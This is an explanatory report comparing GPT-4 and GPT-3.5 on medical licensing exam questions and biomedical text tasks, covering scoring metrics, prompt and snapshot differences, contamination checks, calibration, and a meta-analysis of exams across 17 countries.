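# GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on Medical Text Tasks: What the Difference in Scores Shows

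## The two models and how medical text tests score them

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models from OpenAI. A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and people can use it to answer questions, write summaries or pull facts out of a document. GPT-3.5 was the model behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. GPT-4 followed on March 14, 2023. From that spring on, researchers tested both models on the same medical exams and biomedical articles, and GPT-4 usually scored higher.

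The gap, meaning GPT-4's score minus GPT-3.5's on the same test in percentage points, ranged from more than 30 points on US licensing questions to almost nothing on some writing tasks. Researchers also varied the wording of the question, the release of the model and the way they marked the answers, and each of these can change a score. Interpreting a gap therefore requires checking what else differed besides the model.

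OpenAI has since replaced both models several times. Their scores date from 2023 to 2025 and do not show what current systems can do with medical text.

### GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4

GPT-3.5 is a family of models. OpenAI (2022) built the first ChatGPT by fine-tuning one of them, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The examples were conversations that human trainers wrote, followed by their rankings of competing answers. Other models in the family had no chat window. Developers reached text-davinci-003, for example, only through the API, an interface that lets a researcher's own code send a prompt and store the reply. OpenAI added a chat model named gpt-3.5-turbo to the API on March 1, 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, this was the same model used in ChatGPT.

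Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, reported GPT-4's release to paying ChatGPT Plus users, who had a usage cap. Developers had to join a waitlist for the API, which OpenAI opened in July 2023 to all existing API customers with a record of payment. GPT-4 could in principle take images as well as text, but OpenAI at first released only text input to the public. In this report, "GPT-4" means that text-only model unless otherwise stated.

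The name "ChatGPT" is ambiguous in this literature because it refers to a product that has run on many models. In April 2023, free accounts used GPT-3.5 and subscribers could choose GPT-4. By late 2026, the product ran on GPT-6. OpenAI also used "ChatGPT API" as a name for GPT-3.5 Turbo, as in *GPT-4 API general availability*, until April 2024. Researchers also use the name differently. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) put "GPT-3.5" and "ChatGPT" in separate columns of one results table, treating ChatGPT as a variant of GPT-3.5 tuned for conversation. In *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used "ChatGPT" for a chatbot that runs on either model. When a paper gives only the name "ChatGPT", the reader has to work out the model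 from the date and the type of account.

Testing a model through the chat window also differs from testing the same model through the API. In the chat window, earlier questions stay in the input until the researcher opens a new chat, and the researcher cannot set how much randomness goes into the answer. The API lets the researcher control both. OpenAI also manages the two separately. In February 2026, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but left the API as it was (OpenAI, 2026).

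The type of model name used in the API matters to anyone who wants to repeat a test. A plain name such as gpt-4 pointed to whatever version OpenAI recommended at the time, so the model could change without any change in the researcher's code. A dated name such as gpt-4-0314 pointed to a snapshot, a fixed release that stayed the same until OpenAI shut it down. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, gives the shutdown dates of the snapshots that appear most often in the medical comparisons.

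| Snapshot | Released | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | March 2023 | September 13, 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | March 2023 | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | June 2023 | September 13, 2024 |
| gpt-4-0613 | June 2023 | October 23, 2026 |

*Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirmed the October shutdown of gpt-4-0613. The last GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot had the same end date, and in November 2026 neither model was still on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. Most of the replacements OpenAI suggested there for text models were GPT-6 models. Nobody can now rerun these studies through the standard API, so the only available evidence is what the researchers recorded or published at the time.

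### Kinds of test and the main question sets

Most of the early comparisons used multiple-choice exam questions. They are cheap to mark, and human pass marks exist for some of them.

The best-known test questions come from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise without supervision in the US. Step 1 covers basic medical science and is usually taken after the preclinical years. Step 2, at the end of medical school, covers diagnosis and patient management. Step 3 tests whether residents can apply all this on their own. Candidates need to get about 60% of the multiple-choice questions right to pass, though the threshold changes from year to year.

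MedQA is a public set of USMLE-style questions. Its common version has five answer options and 1,273 test questions. Nori and colleagues call it an unofficial approximation of the exam because its questions come from third parties, not the board that runs the USMLE. MedMCQA has four-option questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. PubMedQA tests reading comprehension more than stored knowledge. The model gets a research question and the abstract of the relevant paper, and has to answer yes, no or maybe.

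Much practical work with medical text is unlike an exam. Chen and colleagues tested the models on question answering and five other kinds of task. Two of these involve extracting information. In named entity recognition, the model must find every mention of, say, a disease or a chemical in a passage. In relation extraction, it must decide how two marked items are connected, for instance whether one drug interacts with another. Document classification means assigning topic labels, sometimes several to one document; one of their sets sorts COVID-19 papers under seven topics. The last two tasks involve writing new text. Summarization means condensing an article into something like its abstract, and simplification means rewriting it for readers without medical training.

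Generated text has no standard answer key, so researchers often ask people to grade it. Chen and colleagues had a senior and a junior resident rate summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and readability. The raters did not know which model had written each summary, and the team shuffled the order and put everything in lower case to remove clues. Other studies ask for a diagnosis in free text and have doctors judge whether it is right. This is closer to clinical use than answering multiple-choice questions, but the score then depends on who grades and how strictly.

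### Accuracy, F1 and ROUGE-L

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Three right answers out of five give 60%.

Accuracy works badly for extraction, where the model can fail in two ways, by missing items or by listing things that do not belong. Suppose a passage names four diseases, and the model lists five items, three of them correct. Its precision, the share of its list that is right, is 3/5 or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the true items that it found, is 3/4 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

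F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a good F1 by listing every possible answer. Chen and colleagues also required exact matches in their entity tests. If the answer key has "acute myeloid leukaemia" and the model returns "leukaemia", the model gets no credit, although a human reader might give it some. For relation extraction and classification, they used macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category. A rare category therefore counts as much as a common one, so a model that does well only on common categories scores low.

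ROUGE-L compares generated text with a reference text that a person wrote. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and usually combines precision and recall in the same way as F1. If the eight-word reference is "the drug lowered blood pressure in most adults" and a model writes "the drug reduced blood pressure", four of the model's five words match in order. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/8, and the score is about 0.62. A model that writes "the drug raised blood pressure in most adults" matches seven of eight words and scores 0.88, although it reverses the finding. ROUGE-L measures only overlap in wording, so it marks down good paraphrases and cannot check whether a summary is true.

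### Chance level and pass mark

An accuracy score means little without knowing what random guessing would score. Guessing gets 20% right on average with five options, 25% with four, and 33% when the choices are yes, no or maybe. If one answer is much more common than the others, a model that always gives that answer will beat these figures without reading the questions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, LLaMA 2 13B, a small open model from Meta, got 25% on the five-option MedQA with no examples in the prompt, which is five percentage points above chance.

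Guessing also affects how to read the pass mark. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. For a score of 60% with five options, *k* is 50%. This correction is rough, because partial knowledge rules out some options and makes real guesses better than blind ones. The number of options can also vary within one exam, and Nori and colleagues print a sample question with six. F1 and ROUGE-L have no fixed floor from guessing, which is one reason not to treat a ten-point gap in accuracy and a 0.10 gap in F1 as the same amount of progress.

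### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison gives both models the same questions, prompt and settings, and scores all the answers by one rule. It also states which snapshot of each model was tested and when. Few published comparisons meet all six conditions.

The models are not always tested on the same questions. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) has a table of USMLE results in which GPT-3.5 scores 51.67% on 389 questions, GPT-4 scores 90.00% on 80, and GPT-4o, a later model, scores 83.05% on 118. The 38-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from GPT-4 having easier questions. The seven-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may be due to chance, because with so few questions its margin of error is more than nine points, though the paper attributes it to a design that favours speed.

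The prompt is everything the model receives, including instructions and any solved examples. Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it has no examples, one-shot if it has one, and five-shot if it has five. Some also use chain-of-thought prompting, where they ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Comparing one model's five-shot score with another's zero-shot score mixes the difference between the models with the difference between the prompts. Nori and colleagues used one short template from earlier work for all the models they ran, with small changes to fit the chat format. Chen and colleagues wrote a longer one, with a description of the task and guidance on each label, and published it with their chosen examples.

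The most important setting is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word. Chen and colleagues set it to 0 to keep variation low. Someone typing into the chat window can't set the temperature, and OpenAI warned at ChatGPT's launch that answers could change when a user reworded a prompt slightly or tried the same one again.

Chen and colleagues again set a good example by reporting which snapshots they used. They used gpt-4-0613 for extraction and gpt-4-32k-0613 for the tasks with long texts, which the name "GPT-4" alone would not distinguish. Studies that give only a product name or an undated model name need at least a date, because OpenAI updated both over time.

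Scoring rules get the least attention. Models do not always answer in the required form. They may discuss every option without choosing one, or write the word "substrate" when the answer key uses a code. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives no usable answer to ten. Its accuracy is 60% if the researcher counts those ten as wrong and 67% if the researcher leaves them out. Nori and colleagues avoided this problem by using an API setting to steer the model to reply with one of the valid letters. The ChatGPT scores they listed beside their own came from another group, which had excluded unclear answers and questions with images. Chen and colleagues let the models write freely, used software to find the chosen option, and found it by hand where the software missed it.

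Researchers cannot control how the models were trained, and OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4 or the contents of its training data. A comparison can therefore show that GPT-4 did better on a test, but not why. Test questions may also have been in the training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 announcement that a minority of the problems in its own set of exams had appeared in the model's training data, but that it still believed the results were representative. If GPT-4's training data included more of a given test than GPT-3.5's did, GPT-4 would have an advantage even under identical test conditions.

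## The first official comparison: US licensing exam questions, March 2023

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Nori and colleagues compared it with GPT-3.5 on official practice questions for the US licensing exam. Four of the five authors worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and the fifth worked at OpenAI. This let them run tests that outsiders could not, including some on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released. Their employers also stood to gain from a high score, so it is useful to check their results against those of other groups that tried some of the same questions.

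### Question sets and prompt

Both official sets come from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), one of the two organisations that sponsor the USMLE. The Self-Assessment is a set of paid practice forms. The team bought 15 forms with 2,173 questions: 1,197 for Step 1, 800 for Step 2 and 176 for Step 3. The Sample Exam has 376 questions, which anyone can download from the USMLE website.

Each prompt began with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge. The question and options followed, then the word "Answer" and an opening bracket, so that the obvious continuation was a letter. The model produced one token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which these models write) and stopped. Before choosing a token, a model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The team used an API setting to add 25 to the score of each valid letter, which raised the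 letters above other tokens without changing their relative order. This produced a usable answer to every question, but neither model could reason in writing before it answered.

For the five-shot prompts, the team drew the solved questions at random from the rest of the same set.

The two models got slightly different prompts. GPT-4 received its prompt as a chat that opened with an instruction to act as a helpful assistant for medical questions. Nori and colleagues do not say which release of GPT-3.5 they used. They describe the chat format as one for models "like ChatGPT and GPT-4", so their GPT-3.5 was probably a model without a chat format, such as text-davinci-003.

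### Scores on the official questions

| Set | Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessment | zero-shot | 83.8% | 49.1% | 34.7 |
| Self-Assessment | five-shot | 86.7% | 53.6% | 33.0 |
| Sample Exam | zero-shot | 84.3% | 56.9% | 27.4 |
| Sample Exam | five-shot | 86.7% | 58.8% | 27.9 |

GPT-4 scored above 80% on every Step in both sets, well over the pass mark of roughly 60%. GPT-3.5 reached 60% only twice, on Step 2 of the Sample Exam without examples and on Step 3 with them.

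The text of the paper does not fully match its tables. Nori and colleagues write that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by over 30 points on both exams, but on the Sample Exam the overall gap is 27 or 28 points. They also give GPT-4's zero-shot averages as 86.65% and 86.7% in the introduction, but according to the tables those are the five-shot averages, and the zero-shot averages are two to three points lower.

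GPT-4 did about equally well on the two sets. The gap is smaller on the Sample Exam because GPT-3.5 did better there, by almost 8 points zero-shot. Most of that came from Step 2, where it scored 60.8% against 48.1% on the Self-Assessment, and from Step 3. Chance may account for some of this, since the gap has a margin of error of about six points either way on the Sample Exam's 376 questions, against under three on the larger set. Differences in difficulty may also contribute. *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), a study by NBME staff, reports that the Step 3 sample questions are notably easier than a real Step 3 form. It found the Step 2 questions generally comparable to the real exam, so difficulty does not obviously explain the largest part of the difference.

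### Scores on MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU

The team also ran both models on public question sets, including MedMCQA and the US, Chinese and Taiwanese exam questions in MedQA. They also used six medical and biological subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test that covers 57 subjects. The last column of the table shows the reduction in error rate from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a share of GPT-3.5's error rate, calculated from the zero-shot scores.

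| Set (zero-shot) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gap (points) | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US, five options | 74.7% | 44.6% | 30.1 | 54% |
| MedQA, US, four options | 78.9% | 50.8% | 28.1 | 57% |
| MedQA, mainland China | 71.1% | 40.3% | 30.8 | 52% |
| MedQA, Taiwan | 82.2% | 50.6% | 31.6 | 64% |
| MedMCQA | 69.5% | 50.1% | 19.4 | 39% |
| MMLU, anatomy | 80.0% | 56.3% | 23.7 | 54% |
| MMLU, college biology | 95.1% | 72.2% | 22.9 | 83% |
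| MMLU, professional medicine | 93.0% | 70.2% | 22.8 | 77% |
| MMLU, medical genetics | 91.0% | 70.0% | 21.0 | 70% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 86.0% | 69.8% | 16.2 | 54% |
| MMLU, college medicine | 76.9% | 61.3% | 15.6 | 40% |

The gap is about 16 to 30 points on all the English-language sets except PubMedQA, the reading test with yes, no or maybe answers, where it is under 4 points.

The gaps vary partly because scores cannot exceed 100%. GPT-3.5 answered 72% of the college biology questions correctly, so no model could have beaten it by more than 28 points there. GPT-4 beat it by 23 points and made about a sixth as many errors. On five-option MedQA, GPT-4 scored 30 points higher but still made about half as many errors as GPT-3.5. The largest improvement is therefore on MedQA if measured in points, but on college biology if measured by the proportional reduction in errors.

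Guessing also affects the gap between the two models' scores. The two US versions of MedQA contain the same questions, but the four-option version leaves out one wrong answer from each. The gap is two points smaller in that version because the easier format raised GPT-3.5's score slightly more than GPT-4's, as one would expect if the weaker model guesses more often. Under the simple correction for blind guessing, the gap in the share of questions answered without guessing is almost the same in both versions, at 37.6 points with five options and 37.4 with four.

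Neither of these explains the small improvement on MedMCQA. GPT-3.5 got half of the questions wrong, which left plenty of room to improve, but GPT-4 made only 39% fewer errors. The set has stayed comparatively hard. When Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 newer models in *From Small to Large*, the best score was 83.8% on MedMCQA and 94.7% on four-option MedQA.

### The ChatGPT column

Nori and colleagues listed ChatGPT scores of 55.1% on Step 1, 59.1% on Step 2 and 60.9% on Step 3 next to their own results on the Sample Exam. The ChatGPT scores came from the preprint of *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023). Kung and colleagues had typed each sample question into a new chat, and two physicians had marked the replies independently.

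The scores in that column are not directly comparable with GPT-4's. Kung and colleagues removed all questions with images, which cut the set from 376 to 305. For the scores in the column, they also dropped "indeterminate" replies, which did not settle on an answer. With those replies included, the scores were 36.1%, 56.9% and 54.9%. Nori and colleagues mention the missing image questions under their table and explain that they chose the setting closest to their own. Both exclusions tend to raise ChatGPT's score, so the column makes GPT-4's lead look smaller than it would if both models were scored by the same rules.

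The 36.1% for Step 1 also needs care. The preprint lists 93 Step 1 questions after removing those with images, but no whole number of right answers out of 93 gives 36.1%, while 43 out of 119 does. The published version lists 119 Step 1 questions, which is too many for a set without images, and its counts for the three Steps add up to 343, not the 350 given in the text. The 36.1% may include image questions marked as wrong. Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, got a much higher figure from ChatGPT, 64.4% on 87 text-only Step 1 questions from the same source.

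The NBME study is the best check on all this. Between February 20 and March 19, 2023, Yaneva and colleagues put every sample question, including those with images, to ChatGPT 3.5 three times. They counted a missing answer or a choice of two options as wrong, as the exam does.

| Test-taker and study | Questions | Unclear replies | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Nori and colleagues | all | none possible | 80.7% | 81.7% | 89.8% |
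| GPT-3.5, Nori and colleagues | all | none possible | 51.3% | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| ChatGPT, Kung and colleagues | text only | dropped | 55.1% | 59.1% | 60.9% |
| ChatGPT, Kung and colleagues | text only | kept in | 36.1% | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| ChatGPT, Yaneva and colleagues, mean of three runs | all | wrong | 63.1% | 70.0% | 60.3% |

ChatGPT averaged about 64% across all questions and runs in the NBME study. If that figure replaces the 56.9% that Nori and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's lead on the Sample Exam shrinks from 27 points to 20. The difference between the two lower scores came entirely from text questions, where ChatGPT scored about 66% and Nori and colleagues' GPT-3.5 scored 58%. Both scored 51% on image questions.

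The 20-point gap is also not a fair comparison, because ChatGPT could write as much as it liked before answering, while GPT-4 had to answer in one token. GPT-4 might also have benefited from writing more, though Nori and colleagues tried a basic chain-of-thought prompt on the Sample Exam and saw no benefit. The two studies probably used different GPT-3.5 models as well, so ChatGPT's extra marks may come from the model, the freedom to write, or both. The sample questions therefore support a GPT-4 lead of at least about 20 points, but the exact figure depends on which GPT-3.5 model is used and how it had to answer.

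### Questions about images the model never saw

About one question in seven refers to a photograph, chart or other image. The team labelled these by hand and found 314 in the Self-Assessment and 49 in the Sample Exam. The team kept these questions in the evaluation, although the models received only the text.

GPT-4 still got most of them right, scoring 68% and 76% zero-shot and 70% and 80% with five examples. GPT-3.5 scored between 41% and 53%, also well above chance. One question describes a man with ten years of heartburn after late or spicy meals and refers to a photograph of his oesophagus. The history alone suggests reflux disease, and GPT-4 chose the option that names its usual cause. When the researchers asked how it had answered without the photograph, it replied that the history was enough. This argument is sensible, but an explanation that a model writes after answering is weak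 evidence of how it reached the answer.

The result mainly reflects how the questions were written. Many questions that come with an image can be answered without it, or contain enough clues to rule out most of the options. The result is not evidence that the model could read an X-ray. Yaneva and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT sometimes described in detail a graph it had never received. They suggested giving human candidates the same questions without the images to see how much the images matter.

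The image questions have little effect on the gap between the two models. On the Self-Assessment, the zero-shot gap is 36.0 points for text-only questions and 34.7 overall. On the Sample Exam, it is 27.8 points for text-only questions and 27.4 overall.

### The unreleased base model

OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict text, then used human feedback to make it follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The team had access to GPT-4-base, their name for the model before RLHF.

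Nori and colleagues report that GPT-4-base scored 3 to 5 points higher than the public model, and suggest that the second stage may have reduced accuracy somewhat. The gap varied more on the official questions. Without examples, the base model led by about 2 to 6 points, depending on the Step. With five examples, it led by at most 2 points, and on Step 1 of the Sample Exam it had no lead.

The second stage of training probably did not erase medical knowledge, because five unrelated questions could hardly have restored it. The examples may have shown the public model what kind of answer was expected. A model tuned for conversation might need that guidance more than one trained only to continue text. The results on five-option MedQA fit this explanation less well, because the base model still led by 3.6 points with examples, compared with 6.7 without them.

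OpenAI also tested both versions of GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into repeating popular falsehoods. GPT-4-base was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement appeared after RLHF, the second stage of training. On the medical exams, by contrast, GPT-4-base was already far ahead of GPT-3.5, so that gap must come mostly from the first stage.

The two versions of GPT-4 have since caused some confusion. The comparison table in Nananukul and Kejriwal gives "GPT-4 (2023)" a MedQA score of 86.1%. That matches the base model's five-shot result on the four-option version, but the publicly available model scored 81.4%. Of the 14 newer models they compare, ten beat 86.1% and twelve beat 81.4%.

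### Confidence and correctness

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is more useful than its accuracy alone suggests, because a doctor can tell which answers are doubtful and check them. To measure calibration, the team took the probability that each model gave to its chosen answer letter, grouped answers with similar probabilities, and calculated the share of correct answers in each group.

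GPT-4 was right 93% of the time in a group of answers with an average confidence of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. Accepting every answer at that level without checking would let through 7 errors per 100 from GPT-4 and 45 from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's high confidence was almost no help in telling whether an answer was right, since 55% is hardly better than its accuracy over the two sets as a whole, which was about 50% zero-shot and 54% five-shot.

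This is perhaps the most striking practical difference in the study, but it applies to a narrow setting. The probabilities are for single letters, and people reading replies in the chat window don't see them. Nori and colleagues note that measuring confidence in longer answers was an open research problem. They also suggest that calibration may improve with model size, but two models are too few to show that, especially since their training also differs. According to Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, a third-party summary, OpenAI's own measurements showed good calibration in the base model and worse calibration after RLHF, which would mean that training affects calibration too.

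### Had the models seen the questions?

OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data, so the team tested for contamination by checking whether the model had memorized the questions. In their test, called MELD, they cut each question in half, give the model the first half and ask it to continue. They then compare the continuation with the true second half, character by character. If both are 200 characters long and 190 characters match, the similarity is 0.95, which is the threshold for a near-exact copy.

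"Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems" first checked that its probe could detect memorized text by running it on SQuAD 2.0, a public reading test that many developers use. GPT-4 reproduced SQuAD questions with 99% overlap in 17% of cases. On the two USMLE sets, the overlap never reached 50%.

A positive result from such a probe is hard to explain except by memory, but a negative result proves much less. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the method has high precision but unknown recall. A model might have learned the answer to a question from a discussion forum without being able to recite the question. Later work suggests how much a probe of this kind can miss. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on medical question sets, removed some of the answer options and asked the models to supply them. The models reproduced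 14% to 21% of the missing options, although they had been trained on the questions.

Nori and colleagues also argue that their official material is behind the NBME's paywall. This is a good reason to think that GPT-4 had not seen the Self-Assessment, but it does not apply to the Sample Exam, which is free to download. Kung and colleagues argued that the sample questions appeared in 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended, and they searched Google for earlier copies of a random selection. This supports the view that GPT-3.5 had not seen the questions, but it would settle the matter for GPT-4 only if OpenAI had disclosed what went into the training data and when. The public sets, including MedQA, were neither behind a paywall nor published after the training data ended. Researchers still combine a completion probe with private sources, for example in *MedFact* (2025), a test of medical fact-checking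 in Chinese.

Even where there was overlap, it may not have raised the score much. Nori and colleagues cite a check by OpenAI that compared GPT-4's results on questions that appeared in its training data with its results on the rest. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that 39% of the multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, appeared in the training data. GPT-4 got 64% of those right and 84% of the others. Overlap therefore does not guarantee a higher score, but the overlapping questions may have been harder. *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, a newsletter article, also criticises the check for its simplicity. OpenAI searched for matching strings of characters, which can miss reworded copies of a question.

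Another outside test, in *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* (2024), suggests that contamination can favour either model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it flagged 82% of the sampled questions as contaminated for gpt-3.5-turbo and 64% for GPT-4. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it flagged 13.5% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 34% for GPT-4. Nobody has comparable figures for the medical sets.

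The results of Nananukul and Kejriwal allow a rough estimate of how large the effect could be. They showed newer models only the answer options of a question and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best model managed this for 26.8% of the questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and a third set. On average, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. If GPT-4 had known a similar share of MedQA, GPT-3.5 had known none of it, and familiarity was worth the same 7.4 points, GPT-4 would have gained about 2 points of the 28-point gap. These assumptions are crude, since a model can remember more than it can reconstruct, and some questions are easy to infer from their options without memory. Still, memory would have to matter far more than this to explain most of the gap.

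### Practice questions and the real exam

On February 10, 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, the organisation that runs the US licensing exam said there was insufficient evidence for that year's headlines that AI had passed it, because the practice questions do not cover the whole exam (USMLE, 2023). The studies had left out pictures, recordings of heart sounds and computer simulations of patient care. The organisation added that it would not be surprised if AI models improved dramatically.

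GPT-4 brought that improvement, at least on multiple-choice questions, but the objection about coverage still holds, as Nori and colleagues accept. They did not score the models on anything like Step 3's 13 computer-based cases, in which the candidate manages a patient over time. They also had no access to recent exam questions or to the scoring rules, and they warn that their figures may not predict the result of a live exam.

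The pass mark is also approximate. Yaneva and colleagues explain that the NBME does not define passing as a percentage of correct answers. It adjusts scores statistically so that candidates who get a harder form are not disadvantaged, and nobody has made this adjustment for the sample questions. This matters for GPT-3.5, which scored close to 60%, but hardly at all for GPT-4, which scored more than 20 points above that. Passing is also a low standard for a doctor, since first-time candidates from accredited US medical schools score on average about two standard deviations above the pass mark.

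An average over a whole Step can also hide weak subjects. In the NBME study, ChatGPT correctly answered 32% of the 25 questions on biostatistics, epidemiology, research ethics and regulation, and 67% of the rest. Nori and colleagues report only Step totals for the official questions, so their results do not show whether GPT-4 overcame this weakness or gained its points on other subjects.

The authors had ties to OpenAI, but there is also outside evidence for the size of the gap. *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?* tested ChatGPT on Step 3 questions from AMBOSS, a commercial study platform. ChatGPT answered 84.7% of 229 questions correctly with GPT-4 and 56.9% of 1,840 with GPT-3.5. The 28-point gap is close to the one on the Sample Exam, although the two models did not answer the same number of questions. No outside group could repeat the tests on GPT-4-base.

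## Licensing exams in 17 countries and regions: the pooled difference and its spread

The NBME's practice questions are American and in English, so they don't show how the two models compare on exams from other countries or in other languages. By spring 2024, researchers had tested the models on licensing exams from countries including Chile and Japan. *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide* (Liu, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. It covers 45 studies of exams from 17 countries and regions, with seven studies each from the US and China. Pooled accuracy was 81% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-3.5, a gap of 23 percentage points.

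GPT-4 also passed far more often. Liu counts a pass in 26 of 29 studies for GPT-4 and in 10 of 26 for GPT-3.5. These totals include studies that reported only a "satisfactory" performance, nine for GPT-4 and four for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 beat the average medical student in 13 of the 17 studies that made the comparison, and GPT-3.5 did so in 4 of 14.

### What a pooled accuracy means

The simplest way to combine studies is to assume that a model has one true accuracy on licensing exams and that each study misses it only by chance. That is implausible here, because the exams differ in difficulty, format and language. Liu used a random-effects model instead. It assumes that the model has a different true accuracy on each exam, and it estimates the average of these. Each study counts towards the average with the weight

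weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the study's own sampling variance, which shrinks as the number of questions grows, and τ² is the variance of the true accuracies from exam to exam. When τ² is large, the number of questions hardly matters. Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, so that τ² is 64. At 80% accuracy, v is 16 for a study with 100 questions and 1.6 for one with 1,000. The larger study has ten times as many questions but gets only about 22% more weight.

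I², a measure of heterogeneity, is the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. It was 95% for GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4, and Liu treated anything above 50% as significant heterogeneity. Because I² is a proportion, it does not show how many points apart the studies' results were.

Liu reports 95% confidence intervals of 78% to 84% for GPT-4 and 53% to 63% for GPT-3.5. These describe the uncertainty about the average score, and with enough studies they would become very narrow however much the exams differed. But they can be used to estimate roughly how much scores vary between exams. GPT-4's interval is 6 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 points. With 29 studies of nearly equal weight, single results then have a standard deviation of about 1.5 × √29, or 8 points. About 95% of exams would fall within 16 points of the average, between 65% and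 97%. For GPT-3.5, with 25 studies, the same calculation gives a range of 33% to 83%, so its average of 58% is of little use for predicting whether it would pass a particular exam.

GPT-4's scores ranged from 52% on a Korean exam to 100% on a British test of only 20 questions. Liu describes the Korean test as that country's medical licensing exam, but Jaleel (2025), in the later review *Evaluating the Potential and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 and 4.0*, describes it as the exam for doctors of traditional Korean medicine. That makes the low score less surprising and the study's inclusion in the pool debatable.

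Liu suggests several reasons for the spread. National exams include questions on local law and ethics, and ChatGPT chose euthanasia as an answer on the Japanese exam, which is illegal in Japan. Scores also seem to have depended on whether the researchers introduced the questions with a prompt. More than half of the studies gave no exact test dates, so some of the variation may come from model updates.

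### The gap within studies that tested both models

Only 14 of the 45 studies tested both models. Another 15 tested only GPT-4 and 12 tested only GPT-3.5, so the two pooled accuracies are averages over partly different exams. The 23-point gap is too large if researchers gave GPT-4 easier exams, and too small if they gave it harder ones. A better method is to calculate the gap within each study that tested both models and then average the gaps. A hard exam lowers both scores, so its difficulty has much less effect on the difference.

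*Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of model accuracy in 36 studies, 17 of which have scores for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One of the 17, discussed below, gave the two models different numbers of questions. In the other 16, the average gap between them is 22.5 points.

In the studies that tested only one of the models, GPT-4 averages 79% (13 studies) and GPT-3.5 averages 62.5% (six studies), a difference of about 17 points. Comparing different exams would therefore have understated the gap in this set. Liu's 23-point difference is close to the within-study average, but the method did not guarantee this.

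The 16 gaps range from 9 to 38 points. The largest comes from 292 questions on the Japanese exam, where GPT-3.5 scored 43% and GPT-4 81%. The two smallest come from a Belgian study with 95 questions and a Peruvian one with 180. Chance may explain some of the smaller differences between gaps, but it cannot explain the whole range, since the difference between the Japanese and Peruvian gaps has a margin of error of only about 11 points. A second Peruvian study, also with 180 questions, found a gap of 18 points, twice that of the first. GPT-4 had almost the same score in both, while GPT-3.5 scored 77% in the first and 69% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

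### Country of the exam and language of the questions

Liu also split the studies by country. On exams from English-speaking countries, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-3.5 57%, a gap of 29 points. On exams from other countries, in their original languages, the scores were 80% and 58%, a gap of 22 points.

The evidence that GPT-4's advantage was largest in English is weak. GPT-4's higher score on exams from English-speaking countries was statistically significant in one of the review's tests (P = .02) but not in another (P = .08). The published intervals imply a margin of error of about 9 points for the 7-point difference between the two gaps, so the true difference could easily be zero.

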